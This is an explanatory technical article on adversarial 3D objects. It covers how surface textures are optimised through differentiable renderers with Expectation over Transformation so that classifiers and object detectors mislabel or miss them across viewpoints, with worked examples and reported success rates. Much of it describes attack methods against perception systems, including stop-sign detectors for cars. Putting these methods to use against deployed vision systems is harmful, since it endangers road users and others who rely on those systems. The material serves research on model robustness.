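# Adversarial textures on 3D objects: how they are optimised through a renderer and how well they hold across viewpoints, renderers and vision tasks

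## What is an adversarial 3D object?

*Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (labsix, 2017) includes photographs of a 3D-printed turtle that Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, labels "rifle". The same classifier labels an unaltered turtle "turtle", and the two differ only in their surface colouring.

The turtle is an adversarial 3D object, a three-dimensional model whose surface colours (and sometimes shape) are optimised so that images of it mislead a vision model. It is a special case of the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output while people still recognise it correctly. Much of the early research dealt with flat images. In a well-known example, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a classifier labels a photograph of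 a panda "gibbon" after faint computed noise is added. An attacker has less control with a 3D object because someone else chooses the camera position.

### Goals and access

A targeted attack seeks one chosen wrong output, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong output. For a classifier $g$, an altered image $I^{\text{adv}}$, a true label $y$ and a chosen label $y'$, the targeted attack needs $g(I^{\text{adv}}) = y'$ and the untargeted one needs only $g(I^{\text{adv}}) \neq y$. The turtle attack had "rifle" as its target. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) reports that the classifier was still wrong from most of the viewpoints where the attack missed this target, and that its most common outputs after "rifle" were "revolver" and "holster". Such outputs count as failures for a targeted attack but would count as successes for an untargeted one.

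Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients, which measure how a small change in each input number affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe the model's outputs. The attacker can still compute the attack on a different model, the surrogate, and then try it on the model of interest, the victim. *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (2023) used the classifier ResNet-101 as the surrogate, then tested other classifiers on photographs of the printed objects.

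*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 24 attack papers, most of which compute the attack through a renderer, the software that turns a 3D scene into a 2D image. Eighteen aimed at misclassification and 17 at missed or faulty detections, so many papers pursued both. Only one paper tried to corrupt estimates of motion, and only one tried to corrupt estimates of depth. Fifteen papers altered texture, seven altered geometry and two altered lighting.

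### Meshes and textures

A mesh describes a surface as points, called vertices, joined into triangles. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021) writes it as a pair $(V, F)$, where $V$ lists the x, y and z coordinates of the vertices and $F$ lists the triangles, each as three indices into $V$. Adding a texture $T$, which gives the surface its colour, makes the full object $M = (V, T, F)$. A texture attack keeps $V$ and $F$ fixed and searches for a new $T$.

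There are three common ways to store the colours, all supported by the open-source rendering library PyTorch3D. The simplest is one colour per vertex. The renderer blends the three corner colours inside each triangle, so no pattern can be finer than the triangles. A per-face texture gives every triangle a small square map. A UV texture is a single image wrapped around the whole mesh. Each corner of each triangle has a pair of coordinates $(u, v)$, normally between 0 and 1, that mark its place in the image. Autodesk's *Texture Vertices and Texture Faces* describes these places as a list separate from the mesh's vertices, with one texture triangle for every triangle of the mesh. Two triangles that touch on the object can therefore lie far apart in the image. The pixels of a texture image are called texels.

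The storage format determines how many colour values the attacker can adjust. A mesh of 5,000 vertices with per-vertex colour has 15,000, while a UV image of 1024 × 1024 texels has about 3.1 million, whatever mesh it covers. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives each mesh face its own colour. It first resamples the mesh into denser triangles, which also gives the attack more faces to colour.

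### From texel to pixel

A texel on the turtle's shell can influence a classifier only by appearing in the image, and several things can alter or hide it first.

The renderer first projects the corners of each triangle onto the image. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$ relative to a simple camera of focal length $f$ lands at $(fX/Z,\ fY/Z)$, so an object at twice the distance appears half as wide. For every pixel, the renderer then finds the triangles that overlap it and, if the object is opaque, keeps the nearest. The colour of a texel on the far side of the object therefore has no effect on this image.

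Then the renderer looks up the colour. It computes three weights that add up to 1 (barycentric coordinates) from the pixel's position in the triangle, and uses them to blend the corners' $(u, v)$ values into one position in the texture. That position rarely falls exactly on a texel's centre, so by default PyTorch3D blends the four surrounding texels, giving closer ones more weight (bilinear filtering). For per-face textures, it takes the nearest cell instead. Finally, shading scales the colour by the light that reaches that point on the surface and may add a highlight.

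Suppose the lookup lands a quarter of the way from one column of texels to the next, and halfway between two rows. The two closer texels get a weight of 0.375 each and the two others 0.125. If the light scales colours by 0.8, then raising one of the closer texels by 0.10 brightens the pixel by 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.03. With the camera and the light fixed, the whole chain consists of such multiplications and additions, and Athalye and Sutskever accordingly treat a render as a linear function of the texture,

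$$I = A x + b,$$

where $x$ is the texture as a long list of numbers, $b$ is the background and $A$ is a large table of weights. (They call the table $M$, a letter already in use here for the mesh.) Each camera position has its own $A$.

Fine patterns degrade especially badly with distance, because many texels then fall within one pixel. Plain bilinear filtering reads only four of them, which can break up a pattern of alternating light and dark texels, while a real camera roughly averages them all, which fades the pattern to its mean colour.

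### Why the attacker alters the object

In an attack on a flat image, the attacker directly changes the pixels that the model receives. Doing this to a camera on a car or a robot would require access to the camera or its data, and Xiao and colleagues point out that an operator can prevent this by securing the camera. The attacker can still change the scene. In their formulation, a renderer $R$ produces the image $I = R(M; P, L)$ from an object $M$, camera parameters $P$ and lighting $L$, and the attacker may change $M$ but cannot edit $I$ directly. One texel can affect several pixels or none, so the attacker cannot set pixels independently of each other, and a change that looks slight in one image may be obvious on the object.

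*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) makes a blunter objection to this threat model. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes far less expertise than making an adversarial pattern, and designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway. This objection is hard to answer for road signs, but it has less force where a covered or missing object would itself raise suspicion, since an altered texture leaves the object in plain view.

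An attack optimised for a single image is fragile. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) describes a picture of a cat that Inception-v3 labelled "desktop computer" after an ordinary attack. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored "tabby cat" as the top label. At Inception-v3's usual input width of 299 pixels, a centred zoom of that size moves even the border pixels by only about 0.3 of a pixel. In labsix's version of the demonstration, a slight rotation removed the adversarial label "guacamole".

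The linear formula may explain why a single-view attack can fail when the camera moves. A small texture change $\delta$ shifts the target's score by roughly $h \cdot A\delta$, where $h$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. The attack makes this sum large by adding up thousands of small contributions of the right sign. From a new viewpoint, the sum becomes $h' \cdot A'\delta$, because each pixel mixes different texels and the gradient changes. Nothing in the optimisation prevents the contributions to this new sum from cancelling.

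### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued roughly, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, that if a slight change in zoom can undo an attack, a car driving towards a sign might be safe from it. They mainly studied YOLO, an object detector, which is a model that finds objects in a scene and draws a labelled box around each.

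They photographed stop signs from a car and used three standard single-image methods to compute perturbations, some against YOLO and some against a traffic-sign classifier. They allowed much larger changes than usual. They printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints and 29% of those altered by an iterative gradient method. At 1.5 m, it detected 28% and 27%. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times while the detector ran on two frames a second. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it output "sports ball" for two frames and was right in the rest. They reasoned that wrong frames would be few, so a car could take a rolling majority vote over its frames.

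These numbers do not fully support the claim in the title. At 1.5 m the detector also missed most of the clean signs, so the match between 28% and 27% is weak evidence that distance had destroyed the perturbation. One method aimed at the classifier reduced detection more at the longer distance. Detection relative to clean prints fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 23% at 1.5 m, which Lu and colleagues attributed to coarser patterns. They described their test of viewing angle as simple. Most importantly, none of their attacks was optimised for more than one view, and they left open whether someone could make an example that works under most viewing conditions.

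Athalye responded about a week later, in a post of 17 July. He conceded that ordinary adversarial images fail under zoom, then presented images optimised over many random zooms, rotations and shifts at once, a method that he and Sutskever named Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Printed on paper, these images still fooled the classifier, Inception-v3, through a phone camera from several distances and angles. The turtle followed in October. These results refuted the general idea that a change of view protects a model, but they left the question open for cars, which need a detector rather than a classifier.

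Lu, Sibai and colleagues examined this difference in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Evtimov and colleagues had made stop signs that fooled a classifier, but only after they cropped each photograph to the sign and resized it to 32 × 32 pixels. Lu and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same material, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that a detector must place its own box and does so imprecisely, so the pattern's position and size vary when the detector labels it, whereas a neat crop removes most of that variation. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown detectors could be fooled, not that detectors were immune.

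By December, three of the four authors had shown otherwise. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) minimised the detector's average stop-sign score over frames from videos of a camera approaching signs. When they pasted the resulting patterns digitally into new videos, Faster R-CNN missed the sign in nearly every frame. The patterns were conspicuous, though, and worked unevenly when printed. Faster R-CNN detected the brighter print of the most extreme pattern in only 1 of 35 frames against a background of trees, but in 22 of 24 frames close up against the sky. Lu and colleagues guessed that tiny perturbations work by numerical accumulation, which any change of view disrupts, and that large ones work because the network recognises them as patterns.

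Later work mostly bears out this mixed result. Attackers can overcome the problem of a moving camera, mostly by making their patterns more visible. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) produced posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances and angles. The signs in *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled a detector with patterns that a person would probably notice. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, explains that such patterns are large because the camera has to be able to capture them. As for the majority vote, *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking objects from frame to frame makes an attack harder but doesn't stop a carefully made one. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still call the risk to automated driving huge.

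### Four changes, and how to count success

The viewpoint, classifier, renderer and task may all differ between the setting in which the attacker computes a texture and the setting in which it has to work. In the expression $g(R(M; P, L))$, moving the camera changes $P$, and using a different classifier replaces $g$. A different renderer replaces $R$, and the physical world, with its printers and lenses, in effect replaces it too. The task changes when the same surface is shown to a detector, a depth estimator or a robot's control model, whose outputs are not simple class labels. Multi-view robustness is the degree to which the object keeps its effect as the camera moves around it. Transfer is success on a model, renderer or task that the attacker did not use to compute the texture.

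The usual measure for all four is the attack success rate, the share of test images on which the attack reaches its stated goal. For a targeted attack on $N$ images it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, g(I_i^{\text{adv}}) = y' \,\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An untargeted attack has the condition $g(I_i^{\text{adv}}) \neq y_i$, and a fair count leaves out images that the model already got wrong before the attack.

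Success rates calculated with this formula can measure different things. In *MeshAdv*, Xiao and colleagues chose 72 combinations of camera and light for each of seven object classes, using only settings in which the model labelled the clean object correctly. They computed a separate texture for every setting and every wrong target label, and succeeded on average in 99.8% of cases against the classifier DenseNet and in 100% against Inception-v3. Each texture had to work only in the view for which it was made, so these rates don't show whether it would work from a slightly different viewpoint. Athalye and Sutskever gave each of their 200 simulated objects a single texture, rendered it under 100 random conditions, and recorded the share of renders that received the target label.

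## How is one texture optimised for many viewpoints?

Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the method used to make the turtle, averages an attack's objective over many views instead of using just one. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, describes the method in full, and texture attacks from 2026 still build on it.

### From one image to an average over views

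The derivation starts from the ordinary targeted attack on one image. Write $P(y' \mid x')$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the target label $y'$ when its input is the altered image $x'$. The attacker looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x'} \; \log P(y' \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p < \epsilon,$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. With $p = \infty$ the limit applies to each colour value separately, and with $p = 2$ it applies to the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change.

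*A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* solves this problem by projected gradient descent. Each step moves $x'$ slightly along the gradient of $\log P$, then clips any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit. With $\epsilon$ set to 2/255 per colour value (two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file), 100 steps make Inception-v3 classify an image of a cat as "guacamole".

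In EOT, $x'$ no longer goes straight into the classifier. A transformation $t$ first turns it into the image $t(x')$ that the classifier receives, and $t$ comes at random from a distribution $T$ that the attacker chooses. For a flat picture, $t$ might rotate it and add noise. For a 3D object, $x'$ is the texture and $t$ is the whole process of rendering it in one particular pose. The attacker now maximises the expected value

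$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y' \mid t(x'))\right].$$

*Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2021) uses the untargeted version, which instead maximises the classifier's expected loss on the true label.

Because EOT averages the logarithm of the target's probability, one complete failure lowers a texture's score sharply, although a texture can still score well with a few bad views. Suppose one texture gives the target a probability of 0.99 in nine views and 0.0001 in the tenth, while another gives it 0.6 in all ten. The first has the higher average probability, 0.89, but its average logarithm is −0.93, compared with −0.51 for the second. The second texture therefore scores better under EOT, and it makes the target the most likely class in every view.

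An EOT texture belongs to one object and has to work across many views of it, whereas the "universal" perturbations of earlier research are single patterns that fool a classifier on many different images. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations do not necessarily keep working when the viewpoint changes.

### Measuring the change in the image

The limit on the size of the change needs the same treatment. Nobody sees the texture file itself, only views of the object, so EOT limits the expected distance between images of the altered and the original object:

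$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right] < \epsilon.$$

A change on the underside of an object doesn't count towards the limit if no view in $T$ includes the underside, but it doesn't help the attack either. Changing a texel that covers ten pixels in a typical view counts more than changing one that covers a single pixel. Because the limit applies to the average over views, a conspicuous change is allowed in a rare view if the other views stay close to the original. Meloni and colleagues used a stricter limit, under which no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$ in any view.

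Athalye and colleagues define $d$ as distance in LAB, a colour space whose three coordinates run from dark to light, green to red, and blue to yellow. Colours that are equally far apart in LAB look roughly equally different to people, which is not true of the red, green and blue values in an image file.

One practical problem remains. Clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original is trivial, but finding the nearest texture that satisfies a limit on an average over all views is not. Athalye and colleagues therefore drop the hard limit and add the distance to the loss as a penalty:

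$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[-\log P(y' \mid t(x')) + \lambda \,\lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2^2\right].$$

Both terms use the same random views, so the penalty adds very little computation. However, the attacker loses direct control over the size of the change. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the object closer to its original look and makes the target label harder to reach, but the attacker can't tell in advance which $\lambda$ corresponds to which $\epsilon$. In their simulations, Athalye and colleagues tried four preset values of $\lambda$ for every combination of object and target.

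### A new set of weights for every pose

To follow the gradient of this objective, the attacker has to know how every pixel depends on every texel. With the pose and the light fixed, the linear formula from the previous section gives the answer, because the camera, the mesh and the lamp set the weights and none of them depends on the colours. For one set of conditions $t$, it reads

$$t(x') = A_t x' + b_t,$$

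with the weights in $A_t$ and the background in $b_t$. The formula stops being exact if light bounces from one painted part of the object to another, or if the renderer cuts off pixels that are too bright.

The pose, by contrast, affects the image in a complicated way. After a turn of a few degrees, most pixels map to different texels and some triangles disappear behind others, so almost every entry of $A_t$ changes. The object's outline also moves, so different pixels show background, and in these simulations every draw has its own background colour. The attacker therefore needs a new $A_t$ and a new $b_t$ for every sampled pose. This is manageable because the attack never needs a gradient with respect to the pose.

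Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the renderer. They have a standard renderer output a map of the texture coordinates shown at each pixel, and they build $A_t$ from that map. Meloni and colleagues object that the attacker must be able to modify the renderer to expose this information. They instead use PyTorch3D, an off-the-shelf differentiable renderer.

The matrix is very large, but almost all of its entries are zero. For a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels and a texture of 1024 × 1024 texels, it has about 840 billion entries. With bilinear filtering, each pixel depends on only four texels, so at most about 1.1 million entries are nonzero. A single render therefore uses at most about a third of the texels, even if the object fills the image.

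If $h$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the chain rule gives $A_t^{\top} h$ as the gradient with respect to the texture. Each texel's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the pixels that display it, with the same weights used to render them. For example, if a texel has weight 0.3 in a pixel, that pixel adds 0.3 times its gradient to the texel's sum.

Linearity also makes the size of the change easier to understand. The background cancels when one image is subtracted from the other, which leaves $t(x') - t(x) = A_t(x' - x)$. In ordinary red, green and blue values, the expected squared distance is then

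$$(x' - x)^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[A_t^{\top} A_t\right] (x' - x),$$

a sum in which texels count more the more often, the larger and the more brightly lit they appear. The conversion to LAB is not linear, so for the actual penalty this is only an approximation.

### The optimisation loop

No one can compute the expectation exactly, since there are infinitely many poses. But the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a random batch of views gives a usable estimate. Each round of the attack has five steps:

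1. Draw a batch of conditions $t_1, \dots, t_n$ from $T$.
2. Compute $A_{t_i}$ and $b_{t_i}$ for each, and use them to form images of the object with the altered and the original texture.
3. Run the classifier on the altered images and average the loss, including the colour penalty.
4. Compute the gradient of this average with respect to the texture, and move $x'$ a small step against it.
5. Clip every value of $x'$ to the range from 0 to 1, so that it remains a valid colour.

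Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses. New poses take a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, leaving at least 8 new poses per step. With only 8 new poses per step, a run of 1,000 steps would cover about 8,000 different poses instead of 40,000.

The tutorial has a much smaller version of the same loop, for a flat picture that has to stay adversarial at any rotation up to 45° either way. Athalye averages over 10 random rotations per step and takes 300 steps, so the classifier processes 3,000 images instead of the 100 in his single-view attack. The loss falls unevenly, probably in part because every step uses different rotations. It is 0.0035 after 200 steps, 0.0066 after 250 and 0.0023 after 300.

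He also points out a convenient way to program the loop. One can treat the random rotation as part of the classifier, and then run an ordinary attack on a classifier that rotates its input at random. (This is also why EOT became a standard tool against defences that randomise their input.)

Some attacks of the same period averaged over a fixed set of photographs. Sharif and colleagues did this for eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, and Evtimov and colleagues did it for their road signs. With this method, the attacker has to take and prepare photographs for each new object. A renderer supplies new views throughout the optimisation, so the texture is less likely to overfit to one set of images.

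### A worked example with three views

Take a texture with only two texels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three views of the object. In each view, let the margin be the target's score minus the best score of any other label, so that the target wins when the margin is positive. Suppose the margins are

$$m_{\text{front}} = 2x_1 - 1, \qquad m_{\text{side}} = -x_1 + 3x_2 - 0.5, \qquad m_{\text{rear}} = x_1 + x_2 - 1.$$

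The original texture is $(0.2, 0.2)$, and the target loses in all three views.

An attacker who considers only the front follows the gradient of $m_{\text{front}}$, which is $(2, 0)$. A step size of 0.4 leads to $(1.0, 0.2)$. An attacker who averages the three gradients, $(2, 0)$, $(-1, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$, follows about $(0.67, 1.33)$. A step size of 0.5 then leads to about $(0.53, 0.87)$.

| Texture | Front | Side | Rear |
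|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0.2, 0.2) | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| After the front-only step, (1.0, 0.2) | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| After the averaged step, (0.53, 0.87) | 0.07 | 1.57 | 0.4 |

The front-only step easily succeeds from the front and happens to succeed from the rear, but it makes the side view worse because $x_1$ has a negative coefficient in that view's margin. The averaged step succeeds from every view. It is also slightly shorter (0.75 against 0.8), so its advantage comes entirely from its direction.

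After the averaged step, the front margin is barely positive, and a small disturbance could make it negative. EOT itself would partly correct this because it averages log-probabilities instead of margins. The gradient of a log-probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1, so the next step would give less weight to the side view, where the target already has a large margin, and more to the front view.

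### When the views conflict

The front and side gradients in the example partly oppose each other, since one would increase $x_1$ and the other would decrease it. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, argue that this happens often when attackers optimise car textures against object detectors. Gradients from viewpoints that are far apart can cancel, while those from neighbouring viewpoints repeat each other and make the step too large.

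To fix this, they sort the views by loss, worst first, and remove from each gradient its component along the earlier gradients. With only the front and side views of the example, the front comes first because its margin is lower. Its gradient stays $(2, 0)$, and the side gradient changes from $(-1, 3)$ to $(0, 3)$, so the side view no longer lowers $x_1$.

If the same change would help in twenty views, EOT counts it twenty times, while this method counts it roughly once, so the result is no longer the gradient of the EOT average. This helps when neighbouring views would otherwise outweigh a difficult one, but it also discards information about how many views a change would benefit.

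A distant car covers few pixels, so a render samples its texture only at scattered points, and the texels between them receive no gradient. Liang and colleagues therefore also give each unsampled texel the gradient of its nearest sampled neighbour, if there is one within a set radius. They report that, with both changes, attack success rates are on average 13.46% higher across distances and 11.03% higher across angles than those of earlier methods.

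Hidden texels cause a different problem if the loss includes a smoothness term, which many attacks add to make a pattern easier to print. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that the detector's loss reaches only the texels visible in the current view, while the smoothness term acts on the whole texture at every step. A pattern on the left side of a car therefore fades while the camera is on the right. The paper's method restricts updates according to visibility. It also blanks out random blocks of the texture during optimisation so that the attack cannot rely on a few sensitive spots. A batch of 40 poses from all directions should cause less fading than a batch of one or two, because most of the surface is visible in at least one image.

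### The test on 200 simulated objects

Athalye and colleagues made their 200 simulated objects from ten 3D models, with 20 random target labels for each. The classifier was Inception-v3, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. They drew each condition uniformly at random from these ranges:

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Horizontal and vertical shift | −0.05 to 0.05 |
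| Rotation | any |
| Background | one solid colour, from (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (1.0, 1.0, 1.0) |

Over 100 new poses per object, the classifier output the target label 83.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would match the target 0.1% of the time.

The standard deviation is large for a mean so close to 100% because most objects produced their target label in nearly all renders, while a minority did so much less often. In an earlier version of the paper, with five models and 100 objects, the mean was 84.0%, the best object reached 100%, and at least one object never produced its target label. Even so, the classifier gave the correct label in only 1.7% of the renders of altered objects, down from 84.0% for the originals.

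Flat pictures were easier, with a mean rate of 96.4% across 1,000 images under random scaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and noise. The worst image in the earlier version still reached 80.1%. One likely reason is that a rotated picture still shows all or most of its pattern, whereas the front and back of a solid object share almost no texels. Each side therefore needs its own pattern that works with the object's shape there.

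The 83.4% measures success only within the ranges chosen for the optimisation, because the test poses came from the same distribution. Rotation was unrestricted, which made the test demanding, but the object was only 1.2 times as wide in the nearest view as in the farthest. The background had no clutter and the lighting did not change.

### Wider ranges need larger changes

Making every range as wide as possible can force the attacker to change the texture more. If the model must predict the target label in every view, adding a view can rule out textures that worked before but can't make new ones work. The smallest sufficient change therefore either stays the same or grows.

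In the three-view example, the texture has to move at least 0.30 from $(0.2, 0.2)$ to bring the front margin up to zero. The minimum distance is 0.33 for the front and side together, and 0.42 for all three views. Adding a view doesn't always require a larger change. The smallest change that works for the front and rear gives the texture $(0.5, 0.5)$, which already succeeds from the side, so adding the side view requires no further change.

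EOT is less strict than this because it maximises an average, so the texture can fail from a difficult view. Widening the range of viewpoints still usually lowers the success rate if the colour penalty keeps the change small.

The tutorial fits this pattern. Athalye raised the limit on the change to each colour value from 2/255 to 8/255 for the version that survives rotation. This is weak evidence, because he did not report whether 2/255 would also have worked. Athalye and colleagues similarly predicted that a more accurate printer would have let them make smaller changes to the textures of their printed objects, since the textures would have had fewer colour errors to withstand.

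If the range of transformations is wide enough, no texture works. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, so that nothing of the texture remains in the image and the attacker cannot influence the label.

### Outside the sampled range

EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside $T$, as Athalye and colleagues state. The objective contains no term for those conditions. For example, if every sampled pose shows only the front of an object, the texels on the back never receive a gradient from the classifier, and a camera behind the object records only the original colours.

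*Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020) tested a logo on a person's clothing that was meant to hide the wearer from an object detector. The logo's texture was optimised using views within 10° to either side. In tests at angles up to 50°, its success fell towards zero outside the trained range. Some of this decline may occur simply because the logo looks narrower as the wearer turns away.

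A texture can also keep working outside the range of conditions it was optimised for. Athalye and colleagues optimised the printed turtle using what they call a crude approximation of lighting, cameras and printing errors, and it still fooled the classifier in very different surroundings. Random variation in simulation probably covers some real effects that nobody modelled explicitly.

Much later work on EOT therefore concerns the choice of $T$. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) designs textures to mislead the vision models that cheaters use in video games. It renames EOT "Expectation over Renderings" and adds field of view and motion blur to the sampled conditions. *Tex3D* (2026) attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It averages over several views at each moment and across the whole task, with extra weight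 on critical frames.

*Beyond the Patch* (2026) takes its poses from short simulated runs in which the robot reacts to the current version of the texture, and it optimises for distant views first, then close ones. A fixed range of poses would suit this setting poorly because if the texture draws the robot's arm to one side, the camera on the arm moves too, and the attack has to work from the new angles.

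## How do gradients pass through a renderer, and what can be altered?

An attacker can alter anything in a scene that affects the image, but needs to know which changes will help. The chain rule gives the answer. If $C$ is the attack's loss, $I$ the rendered image and $\theta$ any property of the scene, such as a texture, a vertex position or the brightness of a lamp, then

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial \theta}.$$

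Backpropagation through the classifier gives $\partial C/\partial I$, which measures how the loss changes with each pixel. The renderer has to supply $\partial I/\partial \theta$, which measures how each pixel changes with the scene, and a renderer that does so is called differentiable. For a texture seen in a fixed pose, $\partial I/\partial \theta$ is the table of weights $A$.

### Colours and lamps

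The renderer behind *MeshAdv* shows why colours are easy. Xiao and colleagues give each face $i$ a colour $t_i$ and multiply it by the light $s_i$ that reaches the face:

$$c_i = t_i\, s_i, \qquad s_i = a + \sum_k l_k \max(d_k \cdot n_i,\ 0).$$

Here $a$ is a uniform ambient light, $l_k$ and $d_k$ are the brightness and direction of lamp $k$, and $n_i$ is the surface normal, the direction the face points. With an ambient light of 0.3 and one lamp of brightness 0.7, 60° away from the normal, the face receives $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. If the face covers 12 pixels and the loss gradient is −0.02 at each, the gradient for the face's colour is $12 \times 0.65 \times (-0.02) = -0.156$.

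The same formula covers lighting. With the colours fixed, the image is linear in the brightness of the lamps, so lighting gradients are no harder to compute than texture gradients. But an attacker who changes the lighting has far fewer values to adjust, because a scene has few lamps and a texture can have millions of texels.

### Why vertices are harder

Moving a vertex tilts the faces around it, which changes their shading. In the example above, a tilt of 10° towards the lamp raises the light on the face from 0.65 to 0.75. Moving the vertex also slides any pattern on those faces across the image. Both effects are smooth, so the chain rule applies to them.

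Vertex positions are difficult to optimise because moving a vertex also moves the edges of its triangles, which can change what a pixel shows. *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* (Kato, Ushiku and Harada, 2017) illustrates the problem with one pixel and one triangle. As the triangle's edge approaches the centre of the pixel, the pixel keeps its background colour. When the edge crosses the centre, the pixel jumps to the triangle's colour. The derivative is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump, so gradient descent gets no signal that moving the vertex a little further would change the pixel. *GenDR* (2022) points out that ordinary renderers are already, in a formal sense, differentiable almost everywhere, but that this does not make their gradients meaningful.

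### Changing the gradient or changing the image

Kato and colleagues' Neural Mesh Renderer draws each image in the standard way, with hard edges, and changes only the gradient. A pixel's brightness jumps when a moving vertex carries a triangle's edge across it. For the backward pass, the renderer treats this jump as a gradual change between the vertex's present position and the position at which the edge would reach the pixel. Suppose the background has brightness 0.2, the triangle has brightness 0.8, and the vertex would have to move 3 pixels. The substitute derivative is then $(0.8 - 0.2)/3 = 0.2$ per pixel of movement. If darkening the pixel would reduce the loss, the renderer sets the derivative to zero, because moving this triangle over the pixel could only brighten it.

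Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, object that an image drawn in one way and a gradient computed in another can make the optimisation behave unpredictably. They change the image instead. Each triangle $j$ contributes to each pixel with a strength

$$D_j = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\pm \frac{d^2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, and the sign is positive inside the triangle and negative outside. With their default $\sigma = 10^{-4}$, the strength is 0.73 at a distance of 0.01 inside the edge, 0.27 at the same distance outside, and about 0.0001 at 0.03 outside. The renderer then blends all triangles, with weights proportional to $D_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)$, where $z_j$ is larger for triangles closer to the camera. As $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ shrink towards zero, the result approaches an ordinary hard-edged render.

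This gives gradients even to triangles hidden behind others, which helps when recovering a shape from a photograph. But at the default $\gamma = 10^{-4}$, a triangle whose $z_j$ is only 0.001 lower than another's gets about 1/22,000 of the other's weight. A larger $\gamma$ increases that share but makes the object look partly transparent. A texture attack doesn't benefit from gradients to the hidden side, because a real camera will not see the back of the object through its front.

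PyTorch3D lets the user choose between these approaches. According to *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D* (2020), its rasteriser finds the faces that affect each pixel and its shader turns them into a colour, so a user can write a new shader without changing the rest of the renderer. Nvdiffrast, a library from NVIDIA, keeps hard visibility but then blends the colours of neighbouring pixels wherever an edge passes between them. The proportions of the blend depend on the edge's exact position, which gives those pixels a gradient with respect to the vertex positions. Neural radiance fields are learned functions from position and viewing direction to colour and density, while 3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as many semi-transparent blobs. Both largely avoid the problem because they build every pixel by blending.

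An attacker who only wants to change colours can mostly ignore these differences, because all the mesh renderers above can compute the gradient of the rendered image with respect to surface colour. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* used the Neural Mesh Renderer but says any other differentiable renderer should work. For a texture attack, it matters more whether the rendered image resembles what the victim's camera will record.

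### What the renderers leave out

The lighting formula in *MeshAdv* leaves out shadows and light that bounces between surfaces (interreflection). It also assumes a perfectly matt surface, which looks equally bright from every direction. A glossy car door has highlights that move with the camera and can cover part of a pattern, and an attack computed with this formula does not account for them. The original Neural Mesh Renderer uses a similarly simple model, with one ambient and one directional light. Nvdiffrast has no built-in lighting model, so users choose what to include. PyTorch3D also leaves some of this choice to users, but its standard shaders, which can add highlights, do not trace bounced light.

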